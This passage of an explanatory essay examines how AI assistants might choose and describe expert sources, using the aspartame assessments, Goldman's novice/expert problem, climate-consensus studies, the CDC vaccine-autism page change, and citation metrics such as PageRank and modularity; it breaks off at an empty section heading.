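# How AI assistants should judge and convey who counts as an expert

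## What an assistant decides when it relies on an expert

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions in ordinary language. People now ask them, for example, whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. An assistant has run no feeding studies and followed no patients, so it has to rely on people who have. It must decide whose word to take, how much weight to give it and how to describe it to the user. There is no agreed method for making these decisions, and philosophers were debating how people should make them long before chatbots existed.

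Food companies have used aspartame in diet drinks and other products since the 1980s. On 14 July 2023, two bodies linked to the World Health Organization (WHO) published assessments of it together. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which the WHO runs with the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, kept its 1981 limit on acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. That is 2,800 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. According to IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), an adult of that weight would need more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day to exceed the limit, assuming 200 or 300 milligrams per can and no aspartame from other food.

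The distinction between hazard and risk in IARC's *Aspartame Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2023) resolves most of the apparent contradiction in the headlines between the two WHO panels. IARC identifies hazards, which means judging whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while JECFA assesses risk, which means judging how likely harm is at the amounts people actually eat and drink. IARC's categories therefore grade the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, and two substances in the same group can carry very different risks. Aspartame is in Group 2B, the third highest of four levels. IARC classified diesel exhaust as a probable cancer hazard in 1988 and a definite one in 2012, without implying anything about the size of the risk. Commentary from the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, attributed the change to new evidence that removed most of the doubt.

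A person who wonders whether aspartame can cause cancer and a person who wonders whether to give up two cans of diet cola a day need different experts, even though both might type the same words. IARC is an expert on the first question but makes no health recommendations, so an assistant that cites it to the cola drinker is answering a question the user did not ask.

The two panels had different jobs, but they also disagreed about some of the evidence. They read much the same studies, and IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) records some differences in how they graded them. IARC's 25 experts had three human studies that bore on liver cancer. All three showed some positive association with artificially sweetened drinks, but the panel could not rule out chance, bias or confounding (some other factor linked to diet drinks that causes the cancer), so it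 called the evidence "limited". It also called the evidence from animals and the evidence on how aspartame might cause cancer "limited". JECFA's panel found nothing convincing in animals or humans. It noted that the gut breaks aspartame down completely into three substances that ordinary foods also release, and that among 12 animal feeding studies the only positive results came from one research group, Soffritti and colleagues. The panels were closer on the human studies than their wording suggests, since the joint press release describes 2B as a category for "limited, but not convincing" evidence. They did differ, though modestly, on the animal studies and the mechanism.

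The US Food and Drug Administration has since disagreed, in FDA's *Aspartame and Other Sweeteners in Food*, that the studies support even the word "possibly". By contrast, foodwatch (2025), a European campaign group, pointed out in a letter to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) that a minority of IARC's experts had wanted the stronger category 2A, "probably carcinogenic". In September 2026, EFSA (2026) reconfirmed the 40-milligram limit and estimated that people in all age groups take in less than that. According to EFSA's *PLS*, a plain-language summary, the available evidence does not support a causal link between current intake and cancer. Jornal de Brasília's *Aspartame não traz riscos para a saúde, segundo agência da UE* (2026) reported that groups that want a ban contested the conclusion.

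### Experts and people who look like experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who knows much more of the truth about a subject than most people and can use that knowledge to work out answers to new questions, not just recall memorised ones. The expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs about the subject, since someone could know more than most people and still know little. Goldman allows a weaker sense of the word, which covers a person who knows a field's evidence and debates thoroughly but has reached the wrong conclusions.

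Reputation plays no part in the definition. Goldman calls someone a "reputational expert" if many people believe they are an expert, whether or not they are one. A doctorate or a professorship is better evidence of expertise than fame, because people already in the field once examined the holder and were satisfied, while most of the people who make someone famous cannot judge the matter. But a credential is only evidence of knowledge, and weak evidence outside the holder's own subject.

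These distinctions matter for an assistant because much of the evidence it has consists of authority signals. An authority signal is a fact about a source rather than about the source's argument, such as a title, a journal, a citation count or a government web address. A source here is any person, body, publication or website to which an answer attributes a claim. These signals probably reflect real knowledge much more closely in some fields than in others.

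### Goldman's problem and his five kinds of evidence

Goldman's paper is about a layperson who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The layperson (Goldman's "novice") has no opinions of their own in the field, or none they trust enough to settle the dispute, and lacks the time or means to become an expert first. A juror listening to rival expert witnesses is in this position. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments the two experts give, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

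A novice is badly placed to judge experts by their arguments, because many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people inside the field can tell whether they are true. A reader of the aspartame reviews may understand the sentence "the analysis made no adjustment for litter effects" and still not know whether the omission ruins the study. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every point and the other never does, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is wary of relying too heavily on this, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are.

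Agreement from other experts seems more solid, and JECFA, the FDA and EFSA do broadly agree about aspartame. The difficulty is telling how far they reached their claims separately instead of copying one another or a common source. Goldman argues that an opinion someone merely copied adds nothing to the original, but Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that this is not true in general. Expert panels usually have some connection to one another. Three of the seven observers at IARC's aspartame meeting also served on the JECFA committee, according to IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024), and the two programmes shared literature searches. These links don't make one panel a copy of the other, and the two reached different conclusions, but a novice who simply counts panels will overestimate the number of independent sources.

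Appraisal by other experts includes ratings and credentials. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of recorded agreement, because it shows that the certifiers were satisfied that the candidate had mastered the methods and facts they considered basic. If the certifiers are wrong about the basics, they certify people who have learned the same errors. Goldman's example of a field with many credentials and doubtful expertise is the mental health profession, based on the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1994 criticism of it.

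An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. In the aspartame dispute, foodwatch passed on the complaint that JECFA's assessment relies heavily on a single industry-funded study from 1981, while IARC and JECFA both state that they screened their panel members and found no conflicts of interest. Both can be true, because an impartial panel can still depend on a study that a manufacturer paid for. A bias that runs through a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to spot, and it makes the evidence from both agreement and appraisal unreliable.

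Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence may be a source's track record, meaning how often its past claims turned out to be true. A novice can check some of those claims because a claim can be esoteric at one time and open to everybody later. This answers the objection that anyone able to mark an expert's old answers would hardly be a novice. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Novices never get a similar chance to check a claim like "aspartame raises the risk of liver cancer slightly". Goldman, who calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom", concedes that a novice will only occasionally be able to find out the track records of the experts in a dispute.

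All this assumes that the person choosing is a novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, separates two broad ways of deciding whom to believe: working out the issue yourself, or working out which testifier is reliable. Goldman and his successors chose the second because a layperson has so little chance of working out the issue. An AI model that has absorbed a large part of the toxicology literature is not obviously a layperson or a toxicologist. Much of the disagreement about assistants is over which of the two they more closely resemble.

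### Where the choice of expert enters an answer

An assistant can answer from what it learned in training, but for disputed or recent matters it will often search first. In a retrieval-augmented answer, software searches for documents and places them in the model's input before the model writes. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built a simple research system of this kind for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, with aspartame as one of their examples. They rephrased each question as a pair of opposed statements ("Aspartame is safe", "Aspartame is harmful"), searched Google for both and took up to 20 pages for each. They converted the pages to plain text and split it into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A smaller model turned the question and each window into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. To score how closely a window matched the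 question, they multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added the products, then kept the best window from each page. A language model then received two passages with opposite answers and had to say yes or no from those alone.

The two aspartame passages they print show how messy the material is. The one for "yes" comes from Medical News Today and describes a study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer in people who consumed a lot of artificial sweeteners. It includes a comment from a biology professor who had no part in the study. The one for "no" is a Reuters story that opens by reporting that IARC is about to list aspartame as a possible carcinogen. Much of its case against a link comes from officials of two trade associations, one for sweeteners and one for soft drinks. Neither passage is by IARC or JECFA.

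Commercial assistants now do more than this. They may search several times, open whole pages and follow up what they find. But a judgement about expertise can enter at the same five places:

1. Search ranking. The search engine puts pages in order before the model reads anything, and an assessment far down the results may never reach the model at all.
2. Selection. The system keeps a few passages and drops the rest. Where closeness to the question decides, as it did for Wan and colleagues, a trade body's page headed "Is aspartame safe?" could easily beat a long monograph that never puts it that way.
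3. Weighing. When two sources in the input give incompatible answers (a source conflict), the model has to lean one way or explain the difference. The models of 2023 did this rather crudely. They sided with a passage more often if it merely began with a sentence announcing that it was about the question, while adding scientific references had a neutral or even negative effect.
4. Wording. "The WHO's cancer agency calls it possibly carcinogenic" and "the WHO's food additives committee considers it safe within the daily limit" are both accurate, and a reader will come away from them with different ideas about diet cola. Whether to give a verdict or a range of opinion belongs here too.
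5. Naming people or works to consult. A user may ask whom to read next, or the assistant may volunteer a name. From then on the user is relying on that person directly, and a bad choice outlasts the conversation.

An assistant that answers without searching doesn't rank or select sources. It still has to decide how much weight to give expert views, how to word them, and which experts to name, using only what it learned in training.

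### Four views of how to choose

One view is that an assistant should defer to consensus, meaning agreement among most of the specialists competent to judge the claim. A second is that it should rank sources by standing, based on citations, journals and institutions, and rely on those near the top. A third is that it should weigh the studies and arguments, regardless of who produced them. A fourth is that it should trust sources according to how often they have been right before.

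The views differ on how much a source's name should count once the evidence is available. Standing doesn't help much in choosing between IARC and JECFA, since the WHO backs both. Someone who would rather weigh the evidence will go to the three liver cancer studies and the Soffritti experiments, but this approach depends on whether a model can assess such studies better than it can judge the people who have already read them. Deferring to consensus avoids that problem, but the assistant must then decide who counts as competent and whether JECFA, the FDA and EFSA hold three separate opinions or something closer to one. Trusting a record requires outcomes that somebody else can check. IARC's 2012 judgement on diesel exhaust supports its 1988 one, but it isn't an independent check because IARC made both. All four views leave open what the assistant should tell the user when the sources it has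 chosen are themselves unsure.

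## The view that assistants should defer to scientific consensus

On this view, an assistant asked a scientific question should find out what most competent specialists think and give that as the answer. If they haven't agreed, it should say so. It should not overrule them because one study or argument looks convincing.

The case for deferring starts from Goldman's point that outsiders cannot tell whether a specialist's premises are true. But they can often tell whether the specialists agree, and agreement is evidence. The simplest version of the argument uses a result usually credited to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose each specialist, judging alone, gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority of three specialists will be right about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. If 100 of them copy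 the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time. And if a shared bias leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time.

Specialists read one another's papers, so they are never independent in Condorcet's sense. Defenders of consensus rely more on the fact that scientists criticize one another's claims. A scientist can build a reputation by showing that an accepted claim is false, and rivals have the skill and often the data to try. If most of them still accept the claim after years of this, it has probably survived some serious attempts to refute it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has made such criticism part of its procedure. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *In Defense of Reality*, anyone can register as an expert reviewer and challenge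 the first draft of an IPCC report. The second draft goes to expert reviewers again and to delegates from 195 governments.

### Anderson's procedure for lay readers

Deferring to consensus is only possible for someone who can find out what it is. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, sets out a procedure for people with a high school education and access to the web. It comes down to four steps:

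1. Rank expertise. Anderson's scale has eight levels. It starts with laypeople, rises through people with a science degree and scientists from other fields, and ends with scientists who publish regularly in the field, those whose findings others build on, and the field's leaders. The weight a reader should give to testimony rises most steeply over those last three levels.
2. Check honesty. Warning signs include conflicts of interest, plagiarism or faked data, selective use of statistics, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.
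3. Check responsiveness to criticism. It counts against scientists if they refuse to share data without good reason, go to the press before making their case to other experts, or keep repeating a claim after a public refutation without answering it.
4. Look for consensus among the people who pass. The evidence can come from reviews of the published research, surveys of experts, or reports by leading scientists, such as those of the US National Academy of Sciences.

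Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms and then to accept it, even if a handful of scientists dissent or a few of those who agree have behaved badly.

The third step needs no technical knowledge, as Anderson shows with an imagined argument about evolution. A denier claims that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A reader who knows nothing about whales can see that this isn't an answer. But if the denier had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have passed the test despite being false. The test therefore misses people who answer objections badly, which is close to Goldman's worry about practised debaters.

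Anderson tried the procedure on climate change, using only results near the top of a simple Google search. Wikipedia articles alone supplied all three kinds of evidence for a consensus. In the same time, an assistant could go much further by reading the reviews themselves, looking up who paid for a study and checking whether a critic answered the replies to their objections.

The procedure leaves some hard decisions to the assistant. Anderson's top levels depend on citations, journals, grants and prizes, so deferring to consensus requires some measure of standing to decide whose agreement counts. Anderson also holds that scientists have no special expertise in value judgements. Even if toxicologists agree on how much aspartame is safe, that doesn't settle whether someone should give up diet cola. Suspending judgement isn't much help to a person who has to decide what to drink today, but an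 assistant can at least tell them how large a risk the specialists are arguing about.

### Counting papers

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, produced the best-known measurement of a consensus, the 97% figure for climate change. They searched a database of journal articles for "global climate change" or "global warming" and kept 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011. A team of 24 volunteers, recruited through the website Skeptical Science, read the titles and abstracts without seeing the names of authors or journals. Nearly every abstract received ratings from two volunteers, on a scale from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit rejection. The two ratings initially differed in a third of cases. Discussion reduced this to 16%, and a third person settled the rest.

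The volunteers counted 3,896 abstracts that endorsed human-caused warming, 78 that rejected it, 40 that expressed uncertainty and 7,930 that took no position. The measured level of consensus depends on which of these groups the denominator includes.

| What goes into the denominator | Endorsing | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All abstracts | 3,896 | 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Abstracts that took a position, with the "uncertain" ones | 3,896 | 4,014 | 97.1% |
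| The same, without the "uncertain" ones | 3,896 | 3,974 | 98.0% |
| Abstracts that explicitly endorsed or rejected | 986 | 1,010 | 97.6% |
| All papers whose own authors rated them | 1,342 | 2,142 | 62.7% |
| Papers whose own authors said they took a position | 1,342 | 1,381 | 97.2% |

The 32.6% figure is a poor measure of agreement, because scientists rarely restate what their readers already accept. By the same standard there would be no consensus on plate tectonics. The authors' ratings of their own papers support this reading. Judging whole papers, they counted 62.7% as endorsing human-caused warming, while the volunteers had found an endorsement in only 36.9% of the same papers' abstracts. But only 14% of the authors who received the invitation replied, and they may not be typical.

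A better reason for caution is that 2,910 of the 3,896 endorsements were implicit. An abstract about storing carbon in soil counted as one if it assumed that this would limit warming. Only 64 abstracts stated outright that humans are the main cause of warming.

The economist Richard Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, objected to almost every part of the method. Searching for "climate change" instead of "global climate change" would have brought in 53,359 papers, so the sample left out about three quarters of the relevant research, though Tol couldn't say which way this biased the result. The raters may have tired, since half of them did nearly all the work, averaging 1,922 abstracts each. Most of the papers dealt with the effects of climate change or with policy, and an expert on carbon taxes who assumes that humans cause warming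 is not giving evidence that they do.

Tol also recalculated the consensus as 91%. He estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong and assumed that correcting them would shift ratings in the same way as the volunteers' earlier corrections had. In *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2014), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues showed that Tol had wrongly applied one average pattern of correction to every category. Because the "no position" category was so large, this turned about 300 of its abstracts into rejections, although the volunteers had found only 78 rejections in total. In the actual corrections, just 1.8% of the disagreements over "no position" abstracts had ended in a rejection. Using the observed pattern, Cook and colleagues calculated a consensus within 0.2 percentage points of the original 97.1%.

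The reply seems right about the 91%, but it doesn't address Tol's better criticism, which is about subject matter. Among the papers on methods and past climates, which are closer to the question of causes, Tol found that 92.8% of those with a position endorsed human-caused warming, compared with 99.4% of the papers on impacts and policy. The difference is real, but 92.8% is still a large majority, and Tol himself has "no doubt" that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause. The dispute therefore affects how an assistant should describe the evidence much more than what it should answer about the climate. "97% of scientists agree" misreports the study, which counted only abstracts that took a position.

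### Asking the scientists

Researchers who survey scientists don't have to guess what an abstract implies, but they must choose whom to ask. For their 2009 survey, Doran and Zimmerman asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who took part, 82% said yes. Among the 77 climatologists actively publishing climate research, 97% did.

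*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of scientists in physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences and health sciences. In June 2023, the researchers invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond, on a five-point scale, to the single statement that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Nearly all the invitations came from someone at the scientist's own institution, and answering took about ten seconds. The survey got 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9%, compared with 7% to 25% for the other surveys of scientists that the paper cites for comparison.

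Overall, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed, which looks low for a claim that hardly any specialist doubts. Lack of expertise doesn't explain it, since 93.5% of the physicists agreed or strongly agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some scientists think nothing is ever beyond reasonable doubt and that some enjoy being contrary. One respondent objected that a virus triggers COVID-19 but that lifestyle and other illnesses also help cause it.

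The results from Argentina suggest how much the wording matters. At CONICET, the country's main public research institution, only 78% agreed in the first survey. The team then tried a new version in Spanish, which said that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19. This time 142 of 143 respondents agreed, and the other was neutral. A fifth of them are unlikely to have changed their minds about the virus in six months.

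Vickers and colleagues advise against reading much into a single percentage. They treat 93% as a baseline, roughly the score to expect from near-total agreement when scientists answer this kind of question in this way. If a similar statement about climate change scored 92%, that would be a strong consensus too. Even the baseline calls for caution, because agreement stood at 95.2% halfway through the survey and fell after a reminder email, so only about 89% of the later respondents must have agreed. Agreement might have been lower still among the two thirds who never replied, though nobody knows.

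An assistant can also use the survey to judge lists of dissenting scientists. If 20,000 scientists answer and 93% agree, about 1,400 do not, so a petition with 1,000 names is compatible with a strong consensus. Vickers and colleagues cite a Discovery Institute list of more than 1,000 people who doubt evolution, including mathematicians, surgeons and civil engineers. If all of these count as scientists, the world has at least ten million scientists, and 1,000 is 0.01% of them. A list of 500 dissenters who all worked in the relevant speciality would be stronger evidence against a consensus.

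Some people object to surveying scientists because science is about truth, not what the majority thinks. Harald Wiltsche, who coordinated the survey at Linköping University in Sweden, told the university's news service that this misses the point of the study (LiU, 2025). A survey can establish what scientists believe, and Anderson's argument is about when their belief is a good guide to the truth. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in the 2024–27 phase of the network behind the survey, now called C-SCOPE, but its work will cover only a small fraction of the questions people ask assistants.

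### Having a model read the literature

A language model can read many more abstracts than two dozen volunteers. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this on a question that physicists have not settled. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance. The accepted explanation for many of them is electron–phonon coupling, in which vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. This doesn't explain the "high-temperature" superconductors, such as the copper-based cuprates discovered in the 1980s, for which there are several rival theories.

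The team began with 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 17,937. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model guided by about 25 expert-labelled examples, then scored how far each paper supported each mechanism, from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive). Of these papers, 5,446 scored above zero for at least one mechanism. They gave some support to 1.79 mechanisms on average, so many supported more than one.

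Support for each theory varied by material and period. Electron–phonon coupling dominated the early literature. After the discovery of the cuprates, support spread to several rivals, especially theories based on magnetic fluctuations and on strong repulsion between electrons. In the early 2000s, the discovery that magnesium diboride superconducts strengthened the case for electron–phonon coupling again, and later that decade the discovery of iron-based superconductors strengthened the case for magnetic theories. Since papers on cuprates outnumber those on any other family, a single total for the whole field would mostly reflect opinion about cuprates. When a user asks what causes high-temperature superconductivity, an assistant should therefore ask which material they mean or answer for each family separately.

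Cheng and colleagues also recalculated the scores to give more weight to papers with more citations and newer methods. Under their formula, a method introduced 20 years before another gets about 37% of the newer method's weight. The reweighting shifted support towards theories based on waves of electric charge for the cuprates, and away from electron–phonon coupling for superconducting elements such as lead. Cheng and colleagues take that as a possible sign of emerging reinterpretations. But the elements are the textbook case for electron–phonon coupling, so the weighting seems more likely to have distorted the results.

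To test whether the scores were stable, the team took 50 random papers and varied the instructions, the wording of the abstracts, the randomness of the model's output and the model itself. The ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same. Changing the model made the most difference, and all five models came from OpenAI, so a wider comparison might have found more variation. These tests show that the method gives consistent answers, but not that the answers are correct. The main check on correctness was that the results fit what physicists already believe about the field, and the paper reports no comparison with a survey of physicists. The method also can't tell whether one paper cites another to support it or to criticise it. It looks useful for discovering that a field is divided, and along which lines, but it would be risky to use it to declare which side is right.

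### When the consensus was wrong

Better measurement doesn't help if the specialists agree on something false. Vickers and colleagues note that in the 1930s, 40s and 50s, scientists in the US, the UK and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift as a hopeless idea. An assistant in 1950 that deferred to consensus and had read mostly American and British journals would have told its users that continents don't move.

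A defender of consensus can answer that the assistant would have had no reliable way to do better. Much of the evidence that changed geologists' minds came from the ocean floor and only arrived in the 1960s. Far more rejected ideas have turned out to be wrong than right, and an assistant that backed outsiders whenever their arguments sounded good would be wrong far more often.

A more careful form of deference might also have caught some warning signs. Anderson counts a consensus as robust only when inquirers with different backgrounds and methods converge on it, but South African scientists were more open to drift than their American colleagues. A worldwide survey could have revealed this split. An anonymous one might also have found softer opinions, since the American geologist Arthur Mirsky later admitted that he had exaggerated his hostility to drift to needle its supporters. But a survey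 of scientists' opinions will not reveal a mistake they all share.

How far an assistant should defer also depends on who is asking. Anderson's advice is for laypeople deciding what to believe, and she regards disagreement at the frontier of research as normal and useful. In 1950, a schoolchild had little reason to believe in continental drift, but a geologist looking for a research project had good reason to take it seriously. An assistant serves both kinds of user, and if it gives the geologist only the consensus, it makes errors in the consensus harder to find. It might do this on a large scale, because so many researchers would get the same answer.

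### When the whole field has a stake

Anderson's honesty check works well when one scientist takes money from a company and the others don't, but it doesn't help when everyone in a field has the same interest. Almost every professional homeopath would agree that homeopathy works, because most of those who stopped believing it have left the profession. An assistant that treats homeopaths as the specialists on homeopathy and defers to them will give bad medical advice.

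Tol makes a milder version of this complaint about climate research. People who doubt that humans are warming the planet are less likely to choose a career studying the effects. Researchers also tend to go along with the accepted view on matters outside their own topic, and a paper on climate policy is less likely to be published if it denies a human cause. All of this would raise the measured consensus without anyone being dishonest.

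One way to check is to ask people who understand the evidence but don't depend on the field. Anderson ranks scientists with "collateral expertise", such as a statistician judging the use of statistics, above other outsiders. Agreement on homeopathy disappears when pharmacologists and statisticians join the panel, while agreement on climate change drops much less when outsiders are included. Doran and Zimmerman's 82% came from Earth scientists in general, most of whom do not earn a living from climate research.

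Outsiders have less at stake, but they usually also know less. The gap between 82% and 97% could mean that climatologists are biased or that other Earth scientists haven't kept up with the research. Most climate researchers would give the second explanation, and they are probably right, but we can't tell from the percentages alone. To find out, an assistant would have to look at why the outsiders disagree, and it would then be weighing arguments, not just deferring.

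### When an official body departs from the specialists

An assistant will often find it easier to look up an official body than to search for reviews and surveys. The website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was long a reasonable place to learn what vaccine researchers thought. One page stated that studies show no link between childhood vaccines and autism. In November 2025 the agency, which reports to health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time vaccine critic, rewrote that page. The change stunned the CDC's own scientists, according to *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), an article on the left-leaning US news site National Memo.

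*Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (Pezzulo, 2026) quotes the top of the CDC page as it stood in July 2026. The CDC says there that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link with infant vaccines. It adds that health authorities have ignored a possible link.

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society for children's doctors in the US, rejected the change and repeated that vaccines do not cause autism. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, says in *Vaccines don't cause autism. Here's how we know* (2026) that decades of strong research clearly support the same conclusion. The paediatricians' response is better evidence of what specialists think, because CSPI is reporting other people's research.

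The CDC's sentence applies a stricter standard of proof without reporting any new finding. No research could meet that standard, because studies can show that any effect must be very small but can't rule out every possible effect. The Argentine scientists had responded to a similar difference in wording. Many were reluctant to accept "beyond reasonable doubt", but almost all then accepted "evidence shows". An assistant that compares only the conclusions of the old and new pages could easily mistake the stricter standard for a change in the science.

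Anderson's procedure handles this case fairly well. A statement by an official body is only one sign of consensus, and here it conflicts with the published research and with the doctors' own society. An assistant that follows the procedure would keep its answer that vaccines do not cause autism. It should still mention the CDC's position, because a parent who has read the page will want to know why the assistant disagrees. An assistant that treats anything on cdc.gov as the consensus would have reversed its answer within days, even though the specialists' views had not changed.

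Official bodies sometimes have good reasons to disagree with specialists. A drug regulator, for instance, may see a company's trial data before outside researchers do. Anderson's third step is then the most useful, because an agency with a good reason can publish the data and answer objections, and an assistant can check whether it has.

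## The view that assistants should rank sources by citations and standing

On this view, an assistant should rely on the sources that other informed people rely on. It checks how often researchers cite a paper, how many websites link to a page or how well regarded an institution is, and gives the most weight to the sources that rank highest. Standing largely settles the answer on this view, whereas Anderson uses it to decide whose agreement counts.

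A researcher who builds on a bad result can lose months of work, so a citation from someone in the field is a small endorsement from a person who can judge the esoteric premises that Goldman's novice can't. A paper with 500 citations has hundreds of these endorsements. Citation databases cover almost every field, including narrow questions that nobody will survey, while surveys of scientists exist for only a handful of topics. A program can compute citation scores in advance and look them up instantly. The scores are also harder to fake than text, because the owner of a web page can rewrite it to suit a search system but can't make a hundred universities link to it.

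### From counting citations to PageRank

A paper's citation count is the number of other works that list it among their references. The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, uses these counts to score a person. It is the largest number h for which h of the person's papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 18, 7, 4 and 2 citations has an h-index of 4. If the top paper had 5,000 citations instead of 50, the index would still be 4. The index can never fall, so it favours long careers, and it doesn't allow fair comparisons between fields with different citing habits.

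Both measures treat all citations alike. PageRank, which Google's founders developed in the late 1990s to rank web pages, gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that is itself important. Imagine a reader who clicks at random. With probability d, usually 0.85, the reader follows one of the links on the current page. Otherwise the reader jumps to any page in the collection. A page's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. With N pages, the score of page p is:

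PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over every page q that links to p)

L(q) is the number of links on page q, so a page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. The same formula works for papers and their references. Suppose that papers A and B both cite C, that C cites A, and that nobody cites B. The random jumps give each paper 0.15/3 = 0.05, and each paper passes on 85% of its score to the one paper it cites:

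- B = 0.05
- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + B)

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives C = 0.135 + 0.7225 × C, so C is about 0.49 and A is about 0.46. A scores almost as high as C with one citation instead of two, because A's citation comes from the top paper and one of C's comes from a paper nobody cites. A and C also get most of their scores from each other, because the random reader keeps moving between them. Papers rarely form such loops because they cite earlier work, but websites and research groups often do.

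A paper's age distorts all these measures. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a study of research on whether pools cause childhood asthma, ranks a 2003 paper first with 26 citations and a 2011 paper sixth with 11. But 11 of the 12 later papers that could have cited the 2011 paper did so, and that share (92%) is the highest among the top six. An assistant that compares raw counts will therefore tend to recommend older work.

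### Looking for camps in a citation network

A citation network is a map in which papers are points and each citation is an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used such maps to measure agreement among scientists. They reasoned that a disputed literature splits into groups of papers that mostly cite their own members, and that these divisions matter less to the network's structure as consensus forms.

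The usual measure of such splits is modularity. Software divides the network into groups, then compares the share of citations that fall within groups with the share expected if the links were random. For example, six papers might form two groups of three. If all the papers within each group are linked and a single citation joins the groups, six of the seven links are internal, or 86%. The share expected by chance is 50%, so modularity is 0.36. If every paper is linked to every other, only six of the 15 links are internal, or 40%, and the two groups can no longer be distinguished.

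Shwed and Bearman tracked how these divisions changed over time, beginning with questions that scientists now regard as settled, such as whether smoking or coffee causes cancer (smoking does, coffee doesn't). Their later article, *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), describes three patterns. Climate research followed a spiral, in which answers quickly raised new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s kept returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat while scientists responded to irrelevant criticism from outside. An assistant could use the flat pattern to recognise a public controversy that doesn't reflect a split among researchers.

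Researchers can also apply the method to questions on which no body like the IPCC has reported. In 2013, during a US Supreme Court case on same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about how having same-sex parents affects children. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) tested this claim with a citation network. They took modularity settling at a low level as the sign of consensus, and concluded that researchers had agreed since early in the century that these children fare no differently from others.

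There are good reasons to doubt that the groups in such a network are opposing camps. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, argued that they are usually specialised subfields, and that failing to cite someone does not signal disagreement. They also showed that if the software treats negative citations as negative, even a small share of them changes the groups considerably. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the groups were for, and that sorting citations into positive and negative requires the expert judgement their method was meant to avoid.

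That is a fair defence of the method's purpose, but it doesn't show that a low score means agreement, because rivals who constantly argue also cite each other. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* reports that modularity in the literature on the journal impact factor, a measure based on a journal's average citations, fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s. But researchers still argue about whether the impact factor measures anything well.

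The score can also change for reasons unrelated to scientific opinion. Software that searches for the division with the highest modularity finds groups even in random networks, according to *Modularity maximization considered harmful*. In *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, modularity rose over two decades but dropped sharply in the late 1990s, after the journals began putting discipline-like labels on their articles. The labels are very unlikely to have made researchers agree about HIV. An assistant can use a network like this to decide where to look for a dispute, but it would still have to read some of the papers to find out whether there is one.

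### Comparing the standing of two sides

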